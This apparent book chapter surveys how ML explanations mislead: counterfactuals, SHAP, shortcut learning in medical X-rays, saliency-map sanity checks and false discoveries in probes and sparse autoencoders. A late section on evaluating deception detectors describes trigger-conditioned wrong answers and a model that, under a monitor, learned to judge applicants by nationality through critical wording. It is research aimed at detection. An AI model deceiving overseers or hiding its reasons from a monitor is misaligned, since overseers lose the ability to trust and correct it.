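The researchers tested for this risk by generating many points around each case, out as far as the nearest correctly classified training case with the opposite label. They ran the model on those points and checked which ones they could connect to training data through a chain of small steps. Depending on the dataset and model, between 29 and 81 per cent of cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The 81 per cent figure came from ProPublica's recidivism data, where on average 27 per cent of the nearby counterfactuals were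 unjustified.

Existing search methods avoided most unjustified counterfactuals. Laugel and colleagues ran three methods on the cases at greatest risk, where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the recidivism data, 94 to 98 per cent of the counterfactuals they returned were justified. The worst result was 63 per cent, on a small dataset of iris flowers. Methods that allow a slightly larger change seemed to do better, probably because their counterfactuals lie further inside a region that contains real cases. The type of model also matters, since logistic regression has one straight boundary and cannot produce isolated pockets.

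### When a local explanation is informative

A local explanation concerns one prediction, but readers usually want to learn something from it about how the model treats similar cases. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask when this is possible. They start with the set of models a reader considers possible and keep those that give the right prediction for the case. Of these, they keep only the models that would have received the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step makes the set less flexible.

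They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity:

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i)\Bigr]$$

The complexity of a set of models *F* measures how well its best model can match random labels, where *n* randomly drawn cases are each labeled +1 or −1 by a coin toss. A set that can match almost any labels has high complexity. If an explanation leaves the complexity unchanged, the models it doesn't rule out can still behave in almost any way on other cases.

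| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the output at the case | Any smooth function | The slope is limited and cannot change quickly |
| SHAP scores | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Some case with the opposite prediction | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit |
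| The nearest case with the opposite prediction | None of the classes studied | Always, for the classes studied |

If there is no limit on how sharply a model can bend, its slope at one patient can be changed without affecting its predictions for anyone else, so that slope gives no information about other patients. But suppose the predicted risk rises by 0.20 per unit of lactate at this patient's level, and the developer guarantees that this slope changes by at most 0.10 per unit of lactate. Lowering lactate by half a unit must then lower the predicted risk by between 0.0875 and 0.1125.

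A similar argument applies to SHAP, although it uses predictions from a much wider region. Its scores depend on the model's average prediction and on cases that share at least one feature value with the patient. A deep enough tree can fit any sample of other cases in tiny regions that avoid those shared values, then adjust its remaining predictions to produce the required scores. The nearest counterfactual avoids this problem because it guarantees that every case closer to the patient gets the same prediction as the patient. Practical search methods rarely offer that guarantee because the counterfactual they find may not be the nearest.

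Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations of complex models give no tangible information without a guarantee of simplicity or stability, and they doubt that such explanations could satisfy the European Union's AI Act. Their theorems don't support a conclusion this strong. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction, so they reveal that average. An exact, non-zero marginal SHAP score for race also proves that the model's output depends on race for at least some inputs, which an auditor would want to know. Learning these facts does not necessarily reduce Rademacher complexity, so the paper's definition can count both as uninformative. The theorems are better read as a warning against using one explanation to predict how a complex model will treat other people.

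As a remedy, Günther and colleagues suggest that developers state how far from the case an explanation holds and how much it can change within that distance. They prove that this makes slopes informative for smooth models with limited slopes, even if those slopes can otherwise change quickly.

### Harmless and misleading omissions

Every useful explanation leaves something out. A list of a thousand coefficients would be complete, but nobody could use it to judge a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was 94 per cent accurate on messages set aside for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism. This explanation left out most of the model, but it showed that an irrelevant word had a large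 effect, which was enough to raise doubts about the classifier. The researchers could confirm the problem by counting words in the data.

An omission is harmless if the missing detail would not change the answer to the reader's question. The lender's debt rule is good enough for a manager who wants to know the main reason for refusals. It would mislead an auditor checking whether the model penalises people for moving house. It could also mislead an applicant with high debt who has recently moved. The rule correctly predicts her refusal, so comparing its output with the model's would reveal no error, but if she pays off the debt, the model will refuse her again because of the move.

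Readers also guess at what an explanation leaves out. Xuan, Small and colleagues (*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, 2023) showed 200 people accurate explanations of simple models and asked them about information the explanations did and did not contain. People understood feature-importance scores and pictures of the decision boundary more easily than counterfactuals or descriptions of the model's structure. But they were more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from these easier formats, and those who did tended to be overconfident. Making an explanation easier to understand may therefore make it more likely to mislead people about what it omits.

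Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The name would suit ProPublica's regression, which summarises who received high scores without establishing how COMPAS calculated them. The lender could also correct its rule by adding that high debt accounts for 180 of the 200 refusals and that the model refuses some people who have recently moved, whatever their debt.

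## When narrow data teach a shortcut and the explanation misses it

A surrogate can hide a feature that the model uses. When data come from few sources, the model may also use a feature that nobody thought to look for, such as a mark in the corner of an X-ray. If the mark happens to predict the label, it is a shortcut. A shortcut comes from how people collected the data, so more data from the same sources will contain it too. Weekend admission, by contrast, predicted deterioration only by chance among the hospital's 300 patients, so data from more patients would probably have removed the pattern.

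Suppose researchers gather 50,000 chest X-rays of ill patients from hospital A and 50,000 of healthy people from hospital B. Hospital A puts a round marker in the corner of every image, and hospital B uses a square one. A model that uses only the marker will classify all of these images correctly, along with any test images the researchers set aside, since those come from the same two hospitals. The dataset is large, but it cannot separate the disease from any other difference between A and B. At a third hospital that uses round markers for everyone, the model would label every healthy patient as ill.

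A model can learn the shortcut even if the sources do not match the labels perfectly. If 90 per cent of the ill patients came from source A and 90 per cent of the healthy people from source B, predicting illness from the marker alone would be 90 per cent accurate. A model trained for accuracy would rely on the marker more than on a real sign of disease that was 80 per cent accurate. At a hospital that used the two markers at random, predictions based on the marker would be right only half the time.

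*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives real examples of shortcuts, including pen marks in photographs of skin lesions and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. A drain is a treatment, so patients who have one have usually been diagnosed already. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite a model for detecting collapsed lungs that had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The overall AUC would overstate how well the model works for untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

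### COVID-19 models trained on separate sources

Early in the pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of patients with COVID-19, so many took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays of 262 patients, taken from scientific papers and websites, and their negative images from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

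The models did well on new images from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish data to be a safer training set, because the positive and negative images came from the same region. But models trained on those data also did well on internal tests and poorly on outside images. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two sets covered different periods.

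Simpler models did not transfer any better. Some of the Spanish patients might have had COVID-19 without visible signs in their lungs, so the researchers also tried counting images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the gap remained.

The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted arrows, image edges and the markers that distinguish a patient's left side from the right. DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers' effect on predictions by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image (5.63 in log-odds) and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one (13.85 in log-odds). As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds more than the marker swap did, and only four raised the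 negative image's odds more. This is strong evidence that the markers can affect the model's predictions, but a test on one pair of images cannot show how often they decided a prediction.

The researchers also trained networks to make negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse. These networks changed lung opacity, which is a real sign of disease, but also markers and image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

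Testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that exists there too. The patients' position in the image differed between positive and negative cases in both datasets, so a model could use it as a shortcut in either. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Their conclusion assumes that shortcuts caused the models' entire drop in performance in Spain. They ruled out several other causes but could not rule out all of them.

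In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* (2021), DeGrave and Janizek advised researchers to collect both positive and negative cases from every hospital. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that better-annotated and less biased data can reduce shortcut learning, but that simply adding data may not prevent it.

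A later audit, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, supports this advice. It used models that were each built to detect one kind of shortcut. The models detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but detected neither difference in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain other shortcuts, because each model detects only the kind it was built for.

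Models trained on positive and negative cases from one hospital can transfer fairly well. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from the American hospital that supplied the COVID-19 negatives, to detect 14 conditions. One network's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 at two hospitals in Hanoi, perhaps because the labels there were more accurate. The alert thresholds transferred much less well. The same network detected 42 per cent of cases of fluid in the lungs at the original hospital but less than 1 per cent at Stanford, although it still ranked those cases well.

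### Shortcuts that explanations exposed

LIME's developers deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using only 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image.

They showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were correct, and the mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, and answered again:

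| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment had no control group, so we can't rule out that a second look at the photographs would have helped even without the explanations. The two mistakes were also a strong hint. Still, 13 more students mentioned snow the second time, which is a large change for such a small group.

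In a larger test, the accuracy of the classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" fell from 94.0 per cent on the original messages to 57.3 per cent on websites about atheism and Christianity. A second version, trained after the developers had removed many misleading words, scored 88.6 per cent on the messages and 69.0 per cent on the websites. Anyone choosing by the original test would have picked the model that did worse on the websites. People who were not experts in machine learning were good at identifying the better model when they saw explanations of both.

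The developers in these experiments already knew about the shortcuts, but *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports one that had gone unnoticed in a public collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, a line of text naming where the picture came from. One classifier's saliency maps for horses highlighted the corner with the tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened sharply, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from car to horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on a neural network trained on the same collection, so that model did not rely on the shortcut.

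The neural network used a different shortcut. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that the software had added around photographs to make them square, and changing the padding strongly affected its predictions. The researchers missed this shortcut when they inspected the network's maps by eye for all 20 types of object, but found it by grouping similar maps automatically.

### Planted tags, stripes and blurs

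In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone who did not know it was there. They used hand X-rays labelled by stage of bone development, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For example, among the hand X-rays, only those of children in the pre-puberty group had the tag.

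To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they took images without it that the model assigned to other classes. They added the cue and counted how many predictions moved to the class it marked. If *j* is that class, the spurious score is

$$P\bigl[f(x+\text{cue})=j \;\big|\; f(x)\ne j\bigr]$$

If the tag moved 900 of 1,000 hand X-rays into the pre-puberty group, the score would be 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

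They then compared saliency maps from the two kinds of model in four ways:

- The known-cue measure compares a spurious model's maps of images with the cue to a map that highlights only the cue. A useful method scores high.
- The unknown-cue measure compares the two models' maps of images without the cue. A high score means that the spurious model looks normal.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of images with the cue. A high score means that the normal model looks spurious.
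- A second false-alarm measure compares the normal model's maps of those images to a map that highlights only the cue. A high score again means that the normal model looks spurious.

The scores measure visual similarity. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
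|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, second false alarm | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown cue | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation traces the output back through the network but keeps only positive contributions.

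The methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. In the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). An auditor therefore could not conclude from a highlighted tag that the model used it. This is a false positive about the model itself, unlike a suppressor's score. One possible cause is that some saliency maps partly trace edges in the image and barely change when researchers randomise the network's weights.

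No method located the blur well. The known-cue score never exceeded 0.35 on any of the three datasets.

The unknown-cue results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal a hidden tag, but for three of the four methods the two models' maps were only weakly similar. The conclusion could still be right, because an auditor usually has no normal version of the model to compare it with, and two normal models trained with different seeds might also produce different maps.

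The researchers tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept that the user defines with example images. When the researchers tested for the spurious cues, TCAV detected the tag and stripes but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as finger joints and the wrist, the results did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps. The other method lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. It listed more images with the cue when the model was spurious, but a user would have to start with an image containing the cue and notice what the listed images had in common.

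### The study with 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The participants included 51 machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 people with no knowledge of the field. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table gives the median ratings:

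| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only people who clearly rejected the spurious model were those who had been warned and saw TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning. This is fair if the purpose is to stop people from using a bad model, since a median rating of 3 is only neutral. But SmoothGrad and TCAV did give people without a warning some useful information, because their rating of the spurious model was 3 with either method and 4 with no explanation, while their rating of the normal model stayed at 4. The influential training images lowered the ratings of both models, so they seem to have made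 people more doubtful in general.

### Why some audits succeed

The successful audits and the planted-cue experiments are compatible because explanations are much more useful to people who are looking at the right images and have some idea what to look for. The students saw snow in the photographs, and 12 of them suspected it before seeing any explanation. DeGrave and his colleagues knew that their images came from separate sources, and earlier research had already found models using text on X-rays. Explanations can also reveal an unexpected shortcut, since Lapuschkin's group did not know about the source tag. But the tag was visible, easy to recognise and present in a fifth of the horse pictures.

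An auditor who inspects ten random horse pictures has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one with the tag (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only one picture in 100 had it, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent, and the auditor would need to inspect 299 pictures for a 95 per cent chance. The imagined hospital has only 60 patients who deteriorated. If a cue appeared in 1 per cent of such cases, the chance that none of the 60 had it would be 55 per cent.

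*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that explanations may not show a shortcut in every image with the cue, even when the model uses it consistently. According to *RoentMod* (2025), experts also have to review large sets of maps by hand. Grouping the maps automatically, as Lapuschkin's team did, reduces this work.

People cannot see some cues no matter how many images they inspect. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that models can predict a patient's sex from medical images in which people cannot see it. An auditor may therefore look at an accurate map and still not understand what the model has found.

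Besides inspecting maps, Lapuschkin's and DeGrave's teams removed or swapped the suspected cue and ran the model again. This also protects against the false alarms in Adebayo's experiment. If a map highlights a tag that the model doesn't use, removing the tag will barely change the prediction.

### Newer medical models

Pedersen and colleagues looked for shortcuts in MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and written reports. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activations, rather than saliency maps. They attached 17 probes to successive layers of the image network and trained them to detect collapsed lungs or enlarged hearts. For collapsed lungs, the final probe had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without, a much smaller gap than in the earlier model.

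The probes predicted collapsed lungs more confidently in the later layers, where artificial cues confined to one part of an image had emerged in earlier experiments. Pedersen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model used drains as a shortcut. The evidence is weak, because confidence also rose for patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, so the probes may have been detecting the disease itself. The drain labels were also unreliable. When the researchers inspected five images by eye, they found drains in three that were labelled "no drain".

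Chapagai and colleagues tested a more practical use of saliency maps, which is to warn a new hospital that a prediction may be wrong. Each of their two networks made 303,768 decisions across the three sites. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the positive predictions were false alarms, depending on the network and site. They scored each map by dividing the share of its importance that fell inside the chest by the share of the image the chest occupied. If plausible maps accompany correct predictions, this score should be higher for correct positives than for false alarms.

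The plausibility score seldom distinguished correct positives from false alarms. For maps from Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, the score's AUC, which measures how well it separates the two, was close to chance (0.48 to 0.54) in five of the six combinations of network and site. The exception was one network in Hanoi, where the score reached 0.62, but the network's own confidence did better, at 0.69. Keeping the half of that network's positive predictions with the highest confidence reduced the share of false alarms from 57 to 42 per cent, while keeping the half with the most plausible maps reduced it only to 50 per cent.

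Combining the map score with confidence did not help either. At the original hospital, predictions with more plausible maps were slightly more likely to be wrong after adjusting for confidence. In Hanoi they were more likely to be right, so a warning system calibrated at the original hospital became less accurate there. Recalibrating it with local labels removed this loss of accuracy but did not clearly improve on confidence alone.

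The experiment did not include doctors, who might notice things in a map that a single score leaves out. Any highlighted area inside the chest also counts as plausible in the scoring, so a map that highlighted a chest drain could score as high as one that highlighted the collapsed lung.

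## False discoveries inside language models and other neural networks

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a visible cue, such as a tag on an X-ray, by removing the cue and running the model again. They also want to know how a network gets from its input to its output. Much of this work studies language models, which are networks trained to predict words in text. Researchers can record every number such a network computes, but they still have to infer the mechanism from a limited set of examples.

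A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by a list of numbers called activations, which the network revises layer by layer. The standard version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers, each with 768 activations per token. Suppose a researcher runs 300 film reviews through BERT to find which activations indicate whether a review is favourable. Although BERT was trained on billions of words, the researcher has only 300 cases with which to test 9,216 features. By chance alone, about 460 of these features would pass a test at the 5 per cent significance level.

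### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A probe tests whether a network's activations carry information about a label, such as whether a review is favourable. Even if the probe predicts the label well on new text, the network might not use that information.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a few active units, chosen from a very large set. It learns to rebuild the original activations *h* from those units:

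$$h \approx b + \sum_{j\ \text{active}} z_j d_j$$

Here *b* is a constant, *z*ⱼ is how strongly unit *j* is active, and *d*ⱼ is the pattern of activations that the unit adds. Researchers name a unit after reading the passages that activate it most strongly, or they ask another language model to name it. They hope that each unit corresponds to a concept the network has learned.

In circuit discovery, researchers look for a small set of components that is enough to produce some behaviour, such as adding two numbers. They switch off everything outside the set and check whether the behaviour remains. This gives better evidence about causes than reading activations, but the result still depends on which prompts and interventions they try.

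### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain where activity appeared to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many small volumes of the fish separately, without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration on a version of the language model BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged its activations over each sentence, and computed principal components, which summarise the main ways the activations vary. Some components correlated significantly, at the 5 per cent level, with whether the review was favourable. A probe also had some success in predicting this for sentences it had not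 seen.

A standard correction for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations, but the probe succeeds for a different reason. A random network still gives each word the same starting numbers every time, so the word "dreadful" leaves a consistent trace in the activations. The probe can learn that this trace goes with bad reviews, which is real information about the text but not something the network learned.

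The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure. More data of the same kind would cure only one of them:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Would more of the same data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on accidents, such as which sentences the researcher used | Yes, but many tests still need a correction |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network poorly | No, the researcher needs another kind of explanation |
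| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | No, but a new kind of experiment might |
| Mismatch | The quantity measured is not the one the claim is about | No, the researcher must change the measure or the claim |

The random BERT result has two sources of error. One is estimation error, and the other is that a probe measures whether information is present, not whether the network has learned to compute it. To separate the two, the researchers compared probes on trained networks with probes on 100 randomised ones. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks. When the probes identified parts of speech in 500 sentences, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random networks.

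These results show that comparing a probe with random guessing credits the network with information that was already in the words. BERT may still have learned something about tone. Its advantage over random networks tended to grow in later layers, and a larger test might have confirmed it.

A third experiment tested whether a small language model, Pythia-160m, represents where places are. A probe on the model's learned word representations alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. After those representations had passed through layers with random weights, a probe still explained about 38 per cent. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the last layer. The model's layers therefore add some geographical information, but a probe on the last layer would greatly exaggerate their contribution.

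### Saliency maps on randomised networks

Researchers tested image explanations on random networks before they did the same with language models. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) compared a network's saliency maps before and after its learned weights were replaced with random ones. In a linear model *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, for instance, the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so an explanation based on the gradient must change when the weights do. A map that stays the same after the weights are randomized cannot reveal what the network has learned.

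Some maps stayed much the same, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods that failed the test. The paper also describes a companion test, in which researchers train a network on shuffled labels and check whether its maps differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Later work narrowed the finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result also depends on the images. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, even guided backpropagation passed the test. In a picture with a single object, a map that traces edges can look much like a map that correctly marks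 the object, so some methods may have failed the original test unfairly.

The test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new explanation method. But a method that passes may still be unreliable. Gradients, for instance, respond to a network's weights but also assign importance to suppressor variables.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

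Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used the Pythia family of language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they compared the trained model with three random versions: one as it was before training, and two with weights redrawn to match the average and spread of the trained ones. As a control, they ran the trained model on input in which each word was represented by new random numbers every time it appeared.

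They trained sparse autoencoders on each version, sampled 100 units from each autoencoder, and asked a large language model to explain each unit. They then gave the language model the explanation and some marked words, and asked which words activated the unit. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. Training the autoencoders on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results in the two model sizes they checked, so a shortage of text does not explain the overlap.

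One unit from a random model was most active on the word piece "Stark", in Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the comic-book character Tony Stark. The automatic explanation was that the unit responded to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, though it seems to respond just to the five letters.

Descriptions of units in a trained model can also be too broad. One unit had the label "economic concepts, development, and business", but all three of its top examples contained the word "Development". The unit may respond to economics in general, but those examples are not enough to tell.

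Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where *pₜ* is the share of the unit's activity that falls on token *t*. With logarithms to base 2, a unit that responds only to "Stark" scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens scores 3. In trained models this figure rose in later layers, while in random models it tended to stay low. Some units in the trained model had both widely spread activity and accurate explanations. Training therefore produced more complex units, but the average explanation score did not reveal the difference.

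### Neurons that change meaning with the dataset

An explanation based on a few top examples can also fail in a fully trained network. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons (single activations in BERT's last layer). Neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from Quora. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and its top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

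To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences. They did not know whether a set came from the top of a ranking or had been chosen at random. Some rankings were based on a single neuron, and others on a random direction, an arbitrary weighted mixture of all the neurons.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
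| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The last row gives a false-positive rate for this kind of reading. Both annotators agreed on a pattern in 14 per cent of random sets, but a single annotator found one in about a third of them on average (the 14 per cent plus half of the 38 per cent in which only one annotator found a pattern). Requiring two people to agree removed more than half of these errors.

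The result for random directions is more worrying because the top sentences really were alike. BERT gives similar activations to similar sentences, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be close together and have something in common. A pattern among them is therefore poor evidence that the network uses that direction to represent a concept. Each text collection also occupies its own region of BERT's activations, so the same direction can pick out a different group of similar sentences in each collection. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections in the study.

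More sentences from Quora would probably have strengthened the song theory, but a sample from another source overturned it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studied are less prone to this illusion, because they are tied to predicting a particular next word and the text came from several sources. It accepts that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest responses all came from one kind of text.

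### Probes with few labels or a change of language

If the units of a sparse autoencoder are the concepts a model uses, they should help most when labels are scarce. A probe that starts with a "living room" unit should need only a few examples to learn to detect living rooms. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Google's Gemma-2-9B model. They imagined a researcher who chooses the probe that does best on validation data, first from several ordinary probes and then from a set that also includes sparse-autoencoder probes.

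The number of training examples ranged from 2 to 1,024. Adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the researcher's options gave no meaningful improvement on average at any size, nor did it help when one label was much rarer than the other. In a direct comparison on data with some wrong labels, the sparse-autoencoder probe did no better than logistic regression. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have chosen a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly.

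Some units failed when the data changed. One, described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 for finding the phrase in English sentences. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Someone who tested it only in English would have wrongly concluded that it detected the concept of a living room rather than two English words.

Other units relied on shortcuts. One distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts more often ended with a space. The unit helped the researchers find this flaw in the dataset, but they could also have found it with logistic regression.

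An apparent success of sparse autoencoders also shrank under a fairer comparison. When Kantamneni and colleagues let sparse-autoencoder probes use every token in a passage but restricted ordinary probes to the last token, the sparse-autoencoder probes did better on 19.6 per cent of tasks. When ordinary probes could use every token too, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent. Kantamneni and colleagues do not reject sparse autoencoders in general. Predicting labels is only one possible use for them, but it lets researchers check the units' names against separate evidence.

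### Detecting deception with few reliable labels

Developers would like a detector that warns them when a language model is trying to deceive them, ideally by reading its activations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has the examples needed to test one, which are transcripts that researchers can confidently label as honest or strategically deceptive. Strategic deception means trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome, so the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals, which a transcript may not reveal.

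A model may make a false statement by reflex, without trying to make anyone believe it. For example, researchers can train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. In another experiment, developers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It could have been hiding its reasons from the monitor or just have acquired a habit of harsher wording.

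Many test scenarios also include an instruction to play a deceptive character, and it's unclear whether following it counts as deception. A prompt can also change what the model seems to believe, so a statement that contradicts its usual answer may be honest in that context.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 transcripts labelled deceptive, but in 90 of them the model was only role-playing. A detector that recognises only role-play would catch 90 per cent of the labelled transcripts and miss all ten in which the model was actually deceptive. Collecting another thousand transcripts in the same way would make the 90 per cent figure more precise, but the figure still would not measure how well the detector finds real deception.

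Even with perfect labels, a small test would leave much uncertainty. If a detector caught all 20 genuine deceptions in a test, its true success rate could still be as low as 86 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If deception is rare, most of the alarms could also be false, as they were for sepsis. Genuine deceptions are scarce, but ordinary replies are plentiful, so developers could at least use those to measure the false-alarm rate.

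Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intention, or use its written reasoning to label its replies. They could also train models to deceive, collect cases from ordinary use, or train detectors on simple cases and hope they work on complex ones. Smith and colleagues think these approaches are valuable but insufficient. They accept that written reasoning is a sound source of labels for current models, though it may not remain so. Researchers who train detectors on simple cases would still need complex cases to test them.

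### Several circuits for one behaviour

Circuit discovery can fail even with unlimited prompts and perfect labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with one input *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two components copy it, and the output *Y* is 1 if either copy is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B$$

If a researcher switches off *B* by setting it to 0, the output still equals *X*, so *A* alone seems to explain the behaviour. Switching off *A* gives equally good evidence for *B* alone. The circuit containing both components also reproduces every output. Every prompt is either 0 or 1, so running more prompts would not distinguish the three explanations. This resembles the Rashomon set, except that here the competing explanations concern a single fixed model.

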